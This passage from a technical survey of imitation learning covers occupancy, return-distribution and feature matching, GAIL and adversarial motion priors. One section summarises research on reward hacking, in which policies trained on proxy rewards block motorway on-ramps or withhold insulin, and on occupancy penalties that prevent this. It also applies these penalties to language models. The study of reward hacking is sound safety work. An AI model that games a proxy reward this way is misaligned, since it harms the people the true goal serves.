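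Laroche and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a policy that repeats one action a fixed number of times and then ends the run. If that action is waiting and the expert always waits ten steps, the expected discounted number of waits is 6.51 with $\gamma = 0.9$. The memoryless policy that matches this number waits with probability 0.949 at each step, so its pauses average 18.7 steps. The average falls to 10.6 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$ and to exactly 10 without discounting. Matching a discounted occupancy measure can therefore get even the average pause length wrong, unless the discount factor is close enough to 1 for pauses of that length.

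Behaviour cloning also learns $\tilde\pi$ if the engineer weights the step at time $t$ by $\gamma^t$. A memoryless clone's loss is lowest when it copies the expert's action frequencies in each state, and with this weighting those frequencies equal $\tilde\pi(a \mid s)$. Switching the pianist's clone from action matching to occupancy matching would therefore leave its tempo as unsteady as before.

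Occupancy matching helps with drift because it also compares the states that the learner reaches. If the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures differ by at most 0.01 in total variation, then no set of state-action pairs has a share of visits that differs by more than 0.01. For every reward between 0 and 1 that depends only on the current state and action, the average reward per discounted step then also differs by at most 0.01, so the engineer doesn't need to know which reward the expert cared about. But steadiness, order and attitude to risk are not averages of this kind, and even an exact occupancy match on the original state doesn't guarantee them.

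### Matching the distribution of a total

Two drivers can both average 30 minutes to the office while one is late far more often. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, proposed matching the whole distribution of returns, where a run's return is the sum of its rewards. The reward can be any number that adds up over steps, such as travel time in seconds. Earlier methods matched the mean return and the average of the worst few percent of returns, but still produced memoryless policies.

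Lazzati and Metelli measure the difference between two distributions by the Wasserstein distance,

$$W(p,q) = \int \left|F_p(x) - F_q(x)\right| dx,$$

where $F_p(x)$ is the probability of a value no greater than $x$ under $p$. For single numbers there is an easier way to calculate it: sort the outcomes of both policies from low to high, pair them off, and average the gaps.

Of 16 typical phrases from the pianist, eight last 4 seconds and eight last 8 seconds. Of 16 from her clone, one lasts 4 seconds, four last 5, six last 6, four last 7 and one lasts 8. Sorting each set by length and pairing the phrases in order gives two pairs with no gap, eight with a gap of 1 second and six with a gap of 2 seconds. The gaps total 20 seconds over 16 pairs, so the distance is 1.25 seconds, although both sets average 6 seconds.

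A small Wasserstein distance between two return distributions also keeps their other summary statistics close. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ and returns lie between 0 and $H$, the means differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the variances by at most $4H\varepsilon$, and the averages of the worst 10% of runs by at most $10\varepsilon$.

Lazzati and Metelli give a three-step problem in which every memoryless policy falls well short of matching the expert. The first step leads with equal probability to a state that pays one point or a state that pays nothing. Both lead to the same final state, where one action pays a point and the other pays nothing. The expert takes the paying action only if the earlier state paid nothing, like a taxi driver who goes home after earning enough for the day. Its return is therefore always 1.

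A memoryless policy's action in the final state cannot depend on what happened before. If the policy declines the point with probability $\alpha$, its return is 0 with probability $\alpha/2$, 1 with probability $1/2$, and 2 with probability $(1-\alpha)/2$. Its distance from the expert is $\alpha/2 + (1-\alpha)/2 = 0.5$ for every $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha = 1/2$ matches the expert's mean return and occupancy measure, but half of the runs still end with the wrong return.

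#### Why not match everything?

The importance of memory is a reason to match the distribution of whole trajectories, but Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can require exponentially many demonstrations. They construct a problem with $S$ states and $H$ steps in which any algorithm, even one that knows the transition probabilities, has an expected total variation error of at least $1/(2e)$, or about 0.18, after $(S-1)^{H-1}-1$ demonstrations. With 11 states and 7 steps, that is 999,999 demonstrations.

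An expert's last action can be hard to learn because it may depend on the entire path. If a million paths are equally likely and the engineer has 999,999 recordings, any given path has a 0.37 probability of being missing from them. If it is missing, the learner has to guess the expert's last action on that path. This is a worst case, since real experts' actions rarely depend on the past so arbitrarily.

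The same lower bound applies to matching the distribution of returns in total variation, because some rewards give every trajectory a different total, and total variation treats any two different totals as completely different. If a clone kept the pianist's tempos but took a hundredth of a second too long over every phrase, its total variation distance from her would be 1, the maximum, but its Wasserstein distance would be 0.01 seconds. Matching in Wasserstein distance is feasible because it tolerates such small errors. This tolerance also suits tempo, since listeners don't notice a hundredth of a second.

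#### Two algorithms that remember a running total

Lazzati and Metelli fix this by letting the policy see the step number and the total reward so far, as well as the state. They prove that there is always a policy with these inputs whose return distribution equals the expert's. This policy takes each action as often as the expert did in the same state, at the same step and with the same total. In the piano example, the total is the number of seconds played. A clone that has played one note in one second learns to play the next note fast too, so it keeps the tempo.

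Running totals can take a huge number of values, so the algorithms round each step's reward to a multiple of some $\theta$. Rounding introduces an error of at most $H\theta$ and leaves only about $H/\theta$ totals to store.

RS-BC, the simpler algorithm, is behaviour cloning with the rounded total added to the state. It counts the expert's actions for each combination of state, step and total, and needs no access to the environment. RS-KT needs the environment's transition probabilities. It estimates the expert's return distribution directly from the recordings, then finds the policy whose return distribution is closest to that estimate by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

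The guarantees differ greatly in how much data they require. For an error of 5% of the largest possible return, the bound for RS-KT is a constant times $400\ln(1/\delta)$ demonstrations, where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. It doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. The bound for RS-BC grows in proportion to the number of states and the cube of the number of steps. Lazzati and Metelli have not proved that RS-BC needs that many.

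They tested both on 50 small random problems with two states, two actions and five steps, in which the experts' choices depended on the past. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the expert's return distribution, with $\theta = 0.05$. MIMIC-MD is an existing method that is given the transition probabilities but returns a memoryless policy.

| Algorithm | 20 demonstrations | 300 | 10,000 |
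|---|---|---|---|
| RS-BC | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| RS-KT | 0.095 | 0.030 | 0.011 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| MIMIC-MD | 0.127 | 0.074 | 0.068 |

The memoryless methods stop improving after a few hundred demonstrations, as the theory predicts, but their remaining error is small for returns that can range from 0 to 5. Random experts have no plan for managing their totals. A memoryless clone would have a much larger error when imitating an expert who aims at a target, as in the three-step problem.

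Coarse rounding hurts RS-KT in particular. With $\theta = 0.5$ and 10,000 demonstrations, its error was 0.106, worse than plain behaviour cloning, while RS-BC's was 0.022. When the expert was memoryless, behaviour cloning did best at every dataset size, so extra memory makes imitation worse when the expert doesn't use any.

In larger problems with 300 states and five actions, RS-BC had an error of 0.166 even with 10,000 demonstrations, about the same as behaviour cloning. The estimate of the expert's return distribution, which is the part of RS-KT that depends on data, was within 0.043 after 300 demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli did not run the linear program on these larger problems because it was too slow.

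These results are for problems small enough to list every state, with a known reward and no recordings of people. If the engineer knows the transition probabilities but not the reward, a polynomial number of demonstrations is still enough to match the return distribution for every possible reward at once, but nobody has an efficient algorithm for computing such a policy.

### Putting the memory into the state

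The usual remedy for missing memory is an extra input $m$ that summarises the past, such as the running total. Treating the pair $(s,m)$ as the state also strengthens the other targets. The occupancy theorem still holds, but equal occupancy now also constrains many properties of whole trajectories, because these have become features of single steps.

| Property of the run | Added to the state | Feature of a single step |
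|---|---|---|
| Steady tempo | Length of the previous note | 1 if the next note has a different length |
| A pause of ten steps | Steps since stopping | 1 if the learner moves off at any other count |
| Letting in exactly one car | Cars let in so far | 1 if the learner goes when the count is not one |
| Total time of the run | Time elapsed | 1 if the run ends at a particular time |

In the first three rows, the feature marks a breach of the pattern. An expert who never breaks the pattern has an expected total of zero, and since the feature is never negative, a learner with the same expected total never breaks it either. If the expert occasionally breaks the pattern, matching the total reproduces the average number of breaches. The last row has one feature for each possible finishing time, so matching all of them matches the distribution of finishing times. RS-KT uses this approach to obtain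 the return distribution from the occupancy measure of the last step.

The choice of summary matters. Suppose that another pianist alternates fast and slow notes, starting with either at random, so that every four-note phrase lasts six seconds. After two notes, three seconds have passed whichever kind came first, so the elapsed time doesn't indicate which kind came last. A clone with elapsed time as its extra input therefore breaks the alternation in half of its phrases, although they all last six seconds. A clone given the previous note's length instead would alternate perfectly.

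Each addition also divides the data more finely, since a counter with ten values creates up to ten times as many combinations of state and memory for the recordings to cover. A learned model can generalise across similar combinations, which the counting in RS-BC does not do. But it may then suffer from causal confusion, like the driving clones that stayed stopped because they were already stopped. Matching occupancy on the enlarged state should counteract this failure, because a car that never sets off spends its time in states the expert never visits, such as "stopped for 60 seconds", and its rollouts therefore earn a low reward.

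Sometimes the memory missing from the state is the expert's current intention. *IDIL* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2024) considers experts who must visit several landmarks in any order and who choose the next one before they move. Different combinations of intentions and movements can produce the same occupancy measure, so matching states and actions alone doesn't recover how the expert decides what to do. IDIL therefore adds the intention to the state. It alternates between inferring the most likely sequence of intentions behind each recording and updating two things: the policy, given the state and current intention, and the rule for how one intention follows another. Each update is an ordinary occupancy-matching problem on the enlarged state. The engineer has to supply a finite list of possible intentions and can optionally label the intentions in some of the recordings.

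### Staying close to a trusted policy

An engineer may want to use reinforcement learning to improve a policy that already behaves acceptably. The available reward is usually only a proxy for what the engineer wants, and training on it alone can lead to reward hacking, in which the proxy rises while the true reward falls below that of the original policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a traffic simulation in which the proxy is average speed. The trained cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway flowed freely while everyone else waited indefinitely.

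The usual protection is a penalty for departing from the trusted policy, and the engineer must again choose whether to measure the departure in actions or in occupancy. In a simulation of diabetes treatment where the proxy prioritised saving on insulin, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the trusted policy's actions, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

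A construction from Laidlaw and colleagues shows how large the discrepancy can become. A policy starts in a good state and can never return once it leaves. The trusted policy leaves with probability 0.001 at each step and the new policy with probability 0.002. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between their action distributions in the good state is only about 0.0004, but with $\gamma = 0.999$ the discounted share of time in the good state falls from 50% to 33%. Making the leaving probabilities smaller and the horizon longer shrinks the divergence towards zero but leaves the drop in time spent in the good state almost unchanged. Laidlaw and colleagues use this to prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can guarantee that a better penalised score means a better true reward.

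A penalty on occupancy does come with a guarantee. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the state-action pairs that the trusted policy visits, and let $g$ be the new policy's gain in proxy reward. The difference in occupancy is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\left(d^{\text{new}}(s,a)-d^{\text{trusted}}(s,a)\right)^2}{d^{\text{trusted}}(s,a)}.$$

If the new policy visits no pair that the trusted one never visits, then

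$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

with both gains in standard deviations under the trusted policy. For a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.5 when $\chi^2 = 1$ and disappears once $\chi^2$ exceeds 2.8.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in four simulated tasks, using a classifier to estimate the difference in occupancy. The table shows median true rewards over five training runs, with $\chi^2$ penalties in both cases. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

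| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Either penalty prevents the collapse, but the occupancy penalty allows more improvement, especially in the glucose task. The comparison uses the true reward to choose the best penalty strength for each method, and an engineer wouldn't have that reward. Leaving actions out of the occupancy measure was also risky. In the traffic task, the $\chi^2$ penalty on states alone scored −2.18, worse than either penalty on actions.

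Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trained policies against the worst reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. Their guarantee, in the same units, is

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \rho g - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

In the example with $\chi^2 = 1$, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.5 to 0.8. However, both bounds are positive exactly when $g^2$ exceeds $(1-\rho^2)\chi^2$, so the newer one gives a larger guaranteed improvement but does not show that any more policies are safe.

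Liu and colleagues' more practical finding is that training the classifier longer improved the worst-case reward even without the new objective. The original method trained it so briefly that the policies still entered regions the trusted policy never visited, where the penalty should have kept them out. Longer training greatly reduced these visits. Adding the new objective improved the worst-case reward further, as expected of policies trained for the worst case, and the policies stayed competitive on the true reward. A variant that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features also shows which features a policy is most exposed to, but it lost some of its advantage when the test used features missing from training.

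When a language model writes one reply to a prompt, the usual Kullback-Leibler penalty is the same whether it compares actions or occupancy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved this from the fact that each state is the text so far, which only one sequence of tokens can produce. They expect the two divergences to differ when models hold long conversations or use tools, because the replies a model receives are then partly outside its control.

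An occupancy penalty on the original state doesn't protect tempo or conventions. If the trusted policy uses memory to keep a steady rhythm, its memoryless counterpart has the same occupancy measure and incurs no penalty. To preserve the rhythm during reinforcement learning, the engineer has to measure occupancy on the enlarged state.

### A procedure for choosing

The designer can start with the properties that other people rely on and write each as a number computed from a recorded run, such as the average gap to the car in front or the number of times the driver pushes in. If the number is a sum over steps and each term depends only on the current state and action, the state can stay as it is. Otherwise, the designer can add the smallest summary of the past that makes this true.

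If demonstrations are plentiful and the learner can't safely practise, behaviour cloning on the enlarged state is the natural first choice. If the learner drifts during rollouts and a simulator or safe test site is available, it makes sense to match the expected totals of the features that matter. Occupancy matching is better when nobody can name those features in advance, but it requires recordings that cover more of the enlarged state and a classifier trained for long enough.

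If people care about how much something varies, as passengers do about arrival times, the learner should track its running total and match the distribution of that total. RS-BC is suitable when recordings are the only data available. RS-KT needs far fewer recordings, but it only works on problems with known transition probabilities and few enough states for its linear program. Matching whole trajectories is realistic only if runs are short, or if a small summary of the past accounts for nearly everything the expert does.

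Before training, it's worth testing the target on two sets of recordings, one from the expert and one in which somebody deliberately breaks the tempo or the convention. If the chosen totals or distributions are the same for both, training won't favour the expert's way, and the state needs another variable.

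## Matching expected totals of chosen features

The classical way to match more than single actions is to choose some features, average their discounted totals over the demonstrations, and look for a policy with the same expected totals. Abbeel and Ng's version, apprenticeship learning, needs no recorded actions if the features depend only on the state. The engineer also doesn't have to specify how much each feature matters.

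### Apprenticeship learning step by step

The engineer chooses $k$ features with values between 0 and 1. From $m$ demonstrations, the estimate of the expert's totals is

$$\hat\mu_E = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\phi\big(s_t^{(i)}\big).$$

The method assumes that the expert's reward is $w\cdot\phi$, a weighted sum of the features. The weights are unknown, but their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) is at most 1. If a policy's totals lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

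$$\left|w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E\right| \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\| \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

The learner's expected reward is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, whatever the weights are. If the expert performs poorly under that reward, the learner performs about as poorly.

To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng alternate between guessing a reward and solving it:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals, for instance by averaging over rollouts.
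2. Find the weights, with norm at most 1, for which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most $\varepsilon$.
4. Otherwise use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list, and return to step 2.

The engineer can then inspect the listed policies and pick one, or mix several. To mix them, the engineer finds the weights that bring the weighted average of the listed totals closest to the expert's totals. The learner draws one policy at the start of each run, using those weights as probabilities, and follows it to the end.

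Abbeel and Ng proved that the procedure always stops and that the number of rounds grows roughly as $k\log k$. They also proved that $\frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$ demonstrations are enough, where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. For 15 features, 95% confidence and an average reward per step within 0.1 of the expert's, this comes to about 19,000 demonstrations.

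In their driving experiment, one of the authors gave one two-minute demonstration of each of five driving styles, including a "nice" one that avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. Five features recorded the car's lane, counting the verge on each side as a lane, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds, the authors chose a policy for each style by inspection. The table shows the totals for two styles, scaled so that the lane figures are shares of the time.

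| | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Right verge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice expert | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Nice learner | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Nasty expert | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Nasty learner | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

The learner recognisably reproduced all five styles, but the experiment could not test tempo because the learner's car always travelled at 25 metres per second. The features also left out lane changes, so matching their totals could not distinguish the calm driver from the restless one.

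### A steady expert and a coin toss

A pianist always takes six seconds to play a phrase. The learner can choose a tempo at which the phrase lasts four, six or eight seconds. The only feature is the phrase's duration, with no discounting because the phrase is short.

Suppose apprenticeship learning starts with the eight-second policy. The expert's total is lower, so step 2 puts a negative weight on length, and the best policy for that reward takes four seconds. The average of four and eight is six, which is exactly the expert's mean, so the procedure stops. The resulting learner chooses between four and eight seconds with equal probability before each phrase, so it never plays at the expert's tempo.

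Starting with the four-second policy gives the same result. With length as the only feature, every reward is a multiple of length, so the best policy is always the fastest or the slowest, and the six-second policy is never the unique best choice.

When squared length is added as a second feature, the expert's average is 36 and the learner's is $(16+64)/2 = 40$, so the two no longer match. Step 2 now produces a reward proportional to $12L - L^2$, where $L$ is the length, which is 36 for a six-second phrase and 32 for a four-second or eight-second one. Reinforcement learning on that reward leads to the steady policy, which matches the expert on both totals.

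If the state includes the elapsed time, the squared total length can be written as a sum over steps, in which a note of $d$ seconds that begins after $T$ seconds adds $2Td+d^2$.

A mean and a mean square together determine the variance. If an expert always takes the same time, the variance is zero, so only one duration matches both features. Other experts need more features, because different distributions can share a mean and variance. For example, an expert who takes four or eight seconds with equal probability has a mean of six and a variance of four. So does an expert who takes six seconds three times out of four, and otherwise takes two or ten with equal probability.

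The coin toss would be the right answer for the pianist in the earlier sections, who tosses a coin before each phrase. The mean length is the same for both pianists, so an engineer who records only the mean cannot tell which of them gave the demonstrations.

### Choosing among policies with the same totals

Feature matching usually has many solutions. The rewards are ambiguous too, since every policy is optimal when all the weights are zero. Two well-known methods resolve the ambiguity differently.

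Three years after Abbeel and Ng, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, used the engineer's knowledge of which features are good and which are bad. They code every feature so that more of it is better, which makes all the weights nonnegative, and scale the weights to add up to 1. The learner then plays a game against an opponent who picks the worst weights for it:

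$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{w}\;\; w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E.$$

The learner can always guarantee a value of at least zero, and a positive value means it beats the expert whatever the true weights are. The algorithm repeatedly finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worse than the expert. The final learner draws one of these policies at random for each run. The number of rounds grows only with $\ln k$, as does the number of demonstrations the guarantee requires. Going from 15 features to 1,500 raises the number of demonstrations by about 70%.

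Syed and Schapire compared their game-based method with Abbeel and Ng's method in a driving simulator with three features. They coded speed as good, and collisions and leaving the road as bad.

| | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Abbeel and Ng | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
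| Abbeel and Ng | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game without an expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The game produces a better driver than the bad expert, but it doesn't preserve the expert's slow speed. Its driver has the same figures as one trained with no demonstrations. This suits an engineer who wants good driving and has only bad examples, but it would surprise anyone who had planned for a slow car. To preserve the expert's speed, the engineer can include speed as a feature twice, once as it is and once with its sign reversed. If every feature appears both ways, the game's value is zero and the learner has to match the expert.

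Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the most random distribution over paths that still has the expert's feature totals. Entropy measures this randomness. When actions have certain outcomes, the solution has an exponential form,

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\,w\cdot f(\zeta)}}{Z(w)},$$

where $f(\zeta)$ is the list of feature totals along path $\zeta$ and $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a path $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely. Learning is simple in principle: raise a feature's weight when the expert's total is higher than the learner's, and lower it when the expert's total is lower. When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

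For the steady pianist, with length as the only feature, this method gives a learner that plays each of the three tempos on a third of the phrases. That is closer to the expert than the coin toss, but the tempo is still wrong on two phrases out of three. If squared length is added as a second feature, the reward can take the form $-c(L-6)^2$. At $c=1$ the learner takes six seconds on 96.5% of phrases, and that share approaches 100% as $c$ grows.

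Maximum entropy makes behavior as random as the matched features allow. This avoids assuming preferences the expert never showed, but it also randomizes any of the expert's habits that the engineer left out of the features.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of recorded routes from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The 22 features were the miles driven on each kind of road and the number of turns of each kind. On 7,403 held-out trips, the most likely predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%, and a model that chose each turn by its expected future reward reached 77.3%.

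The last comparison is close, but the turn-by-turn model has an odd bias. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first road. The turn-by-turn model gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each, while maximum entropy over whole paths gives each route one third.

### Letting a classifier find the features

Step 2 of apprenticeship learning finds weights that separate the expert's feature totals from the learner's. Abbeel and Ng noted that the same calculation trains a support vector machine, a standard classifier. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a forum post, describes the procedure as a contest between a program that learns to recognise the expert and another that searches for behaviour the first will classify as the expert's. A more flexible classifier can find differences between the expert's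 behaviour and the learner's that nobody listed in advance.

Ho and Ermon (2016) observed in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that a short list of features may not be able to express a reward that explains the expert's behaviour. With one feature for every state-action pair, feature matching is the same as occupancy matching. But in a large environment, a finite set of recordings misses most pairs, and an exact match would require the learner never to visit them.

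Their compromise is a neural network $D(s,a)$, the discriminator, that estimates the probability that a pair came from the learner. The training objective is

$$\min_\pi\,\max_D\;\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log D(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{E}\left[\log\left(1-D(s,a)\right)\right],$$

usually with a small bonus for randomness in the policy. With an ideal discriminator, this minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of distance that is zero only when the two occupancy measures are equal.

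Ho and Ermon compared the adversarial method with cloning and two versions of linear feature matching on nine simulated control tasks. The linear methods mostly did well on three classic small tasks, such as balancing a pole, but did worse than random actions on a four-legged walker called Ant. The adversarial method nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the larger walking tasks. On the humanoid, the hardest of these, it equalled the expert with every amount of data tested, while cloning never passed 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed less data on a simple reaching task. The adversarial method also needed about as much practice in the environment as training the expert had taken.

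These scores measure task reward, so they show that the learner walked as far and as efficiently as the expert, but they give little information about the learner's gait.

### Three kinds of moments

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) puts cloning, feature matching and adversarial imitation into one framework. A moment is the expected value of a function of behaviour, and an expected feature total is one example. In each method, the learner plays against an opponent that looks for the function whose expected value differs most between learner and expert. The methods differ in which functions the opponent may use and in whose states it evaluates them.

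Reward moments compare the total of a function $f(s,a)$ over the learner's rollouts with its total over the expert's runs. The other two kinds use value functions. A value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following some policy. The imitation gap equals the sum, over the states the expert visits, of the value of the expert's action minus the value of the learner's action, where both values assume the learner acts from then on. These values are unknown, so the learner matches the expert on every candidate value function. Matching these off-policy value moments requires only recordings of the expert, and cloning belongs to this class.

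On-policy value moments compare the learner's and expert's actions in states the learner visits, using values calculated as if the expert acts from then on. This requires an expert who can label those states. DAgger is the best-known example.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the average mismatch per step after training, $H$ the number of steps, and $c$ the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. The bounds below hold up to constant factors.

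| Moments | Rollouts needed? | Expert on call? | Largest possible gap | Gap on some problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Yes | No | $\varepsilon H$ | $\varepsilon H$ |
| Off-policy value | No | No | $\varepsilon H^2$ | $\varepsilon H^2$ |
| On-policy value | Yes | Yes | $\varepsilon c H$ | $\varepsilon H$ |

Swamy and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cliff. If the learner takes one wrong action at the first step, it falls off and loses a point on every remaining step. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps and the average mismatch is 0.001. With reward moments, the fall counts as a mismatch on all 100 steps, so the learner can fall on at most about one run in 1,000, an average loss of 0.1 points. With off-policy value moments, the comparison covers only states the expert visits, so the error counts on just one step in 100. The learner can then fall on one run in ten and lose about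 10 points on average.

Reward matching has a better bound but requires a harder search. If each step offers three actions and every sequence leads somewhere different, a ten-step run has 59,049 possible paths, whereas a learner that matches values in fixed states compares only 30 actions. The better bound can also be hard to reach. On a cliff, keeping $\varepsilon$ small requires an error rate at the edge that shrinks as runs get longer.

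All of these bounds apply only to rewards that the opponent's functions can express. If no function in the class measures lane changes, the bounds don't cover them. A narrow class can still help when it leaves out an expert habit that doesn't matter. In a simulated flight through a forest, the expert passed trees on either side, and a learner that matched the average action flew straight into them. DAgger did the same despite its corrections. The learner got through when it matched moments that measured swerving away from a tree, regardless of direction.

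### Movement styles from motion clips

Animators want a character to reach its target and also to move in a particular way, for example like a zombie. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, gave each of these aims its own reward:

$$r = w_{\text{task}}\,r_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{style}}\,r_{\text{style}}.$$

The engineer writes the task reward, such as progress towards a target. The style reward comes from an "adversarial motion prior", a discriminator trained to distinguish recorded motion clips from the character's own movement. Both rewards had a weight of 0.5 in the main experiments. The clips need no labels or recorded actions, and one prior can serve several tasks.

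The discriminator sees two consecutive frames, described by the velocity and rotation of the pelvis, the angles and velocities of the joints, and the positions of the hands and feet. It learns to output $D=1$ for the clips and $D=-1$ for the character, and the style reward is

$$r_{\text{style}} = \max\left[0,\; 1-\tfrac14(D-1)^2\right].$$

If a movement is equally common in the clips and in the character's behaviour, the ideal output is 0 and the reward is 0.75. If it is three times as common in the clips, the output is 0.5 and the reward is 0.94. If it is three times as common in the character's behaviour, the reward drops to 0.44.

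Peng and colleagues trained simulated humanoids, a dog and a Tyrannosaurus to walk, dribble a ball and cross obstacles in the styles of different motion clips. They describe the movements learned from single clips as nearly indistinguishable from the recordings. Training a single policy took 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores.

This is good evidence that a discriminator can capture posture and coordination, but weaker evidence about tempo. In the task of moving in a given direction, the researchers set the overall pace themselves through the reward, which included a target speed between 1 and 5 metres per second, fixed at 1 for slow styles such as the zombie walk. The two frames are also only a thirtieth of a second apart, so they show how fast each leg is moving but not whether this stride takes as long as the last one. An even gait and an uneven one could therefore produce the same mix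 of transitions.

Motion priors are now common in humanoid robotics, where a similar division of labour often applies. Cheng et al. (2026), in *Learning Roller-Skating Motions of Humanoid Robots Based on Adversarial Motion Priors*, use task rewards for velocity, posture and safe contact, and the prior for two styles of skating. Other recent work changes what the discriminator sees or when it applies:

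- **Longer windows.** *Learning Human-Like Badminton Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the discriminator five frames to capture how movement unfolds over time. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) also allows a short history of poses and velocities, and adds a separate adapter to the ordinary prior.
- **Separate styles.** *T-GMP* (2026) warns that several styles for the same task can merge into one during training, and gives the discriminator the shape of the terrain so that each style stays with its own ground. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) uses 90 clips of people dodging and trains one discriminator for each of four directions.
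- **Conflict with the task.** *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves the prior out for gaits in which it would discourage the necessary speed or jump height. *DAMP* (2026) adjusts the balance between the task and style rewards during training.
- **Other quantities.** *ADP* (2026) argues that joint angles and speeds miss what a robot needs to recover from a push, namely control of its momentum and its contact with the ground. It therefore matches features of the dynamics instead.

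All these changes put some of the engineer's knowledge back into a method designed to work without it. The engineer chooses the discriminator's inputs and how long a stretch of behaviour they cover, although the discriminator still learns how to weigh and combine them.

### A swarm that could not hold a steady speed

Kraus and Kuckling (2026), in *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms*, tested tempo more directly. They trained a shared policy for three wheeled robots on six missions, three of which concerned speed: standing still, driving at full speed, and driving at a constant 0.1 metres per second. For each mission, they trained five times on demonstrations steered by a person and five times on demonstrations from policies trained with an explicit reward.

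The discriminator received the robots' actions and 23 numbers describing the swarm at each step. These numbers covered the average speed, how closely the robots were grouped, how recently they had visited each part of the arena, and how they moved between coloured patches on the floor. Each robot acted only on its own sensor readings, which included its current speed.

The learned policies did about as well as the demonstrations at standing still and at driving at full speed. At full speed, they scored higher than the human-steered demonstrations because they steered in curves, whereas the demonstration robots drove straight to a wall, stopped and turned on the spot. The policies still used space as their demonstrators had. Those trained on the human-steered runs covered the whole arena, and those trained on the other runs turned almost in place.

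On the controlled-speed task, imitation failed with both kinds of demonstration. The demonstrators moved at the target speed almost constantly, but the learners kept stopping and starting at random and seemed to do slightly worse than untrained policies. Kraus and Kuckling do not know why. A missing feature doesn't obviously explain the failure, because average speed was an input at every step. The policy network was also complex enough for the task, since the same design held a steady speed when trained with an explicit reward.

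The steady pianist suggests a possible cause. The robots can learn to stop or move at full speed from a reward that simply falls or rises with speed, because those speeds lie at the ends of their range. A speed of 0.1 lies inside the range, so the reward needs to peak there. If the discriminator mostly learned whether the robots were currently too fast or too slow, its reward would push them from one end of the range to the other. Kraus and Kuckling did not test this, but plotting the learned reward against speed would be a simple way to check.

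Another mission shows how averages over time can hide the important part of a demonstration. When the task was to gather, the person brought the robots together quickly and left them there for the rest of the 51 seconds. Most steps therefore showed robots standing still, and the learners mostly stood still wherever they started. Demonstrators that kept moving after gathering were easier to imitate.

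### What a missing feature costs

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee weakens gradually when the features describe the reward imperfectly. If the true reward differs from the best weighted sum of features by at most $e$ in any state, the learner can lose up to $2e/(1-\gamma)$ more than the original bound allows. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $e=0.001$, the extra loss is at most 0.2.

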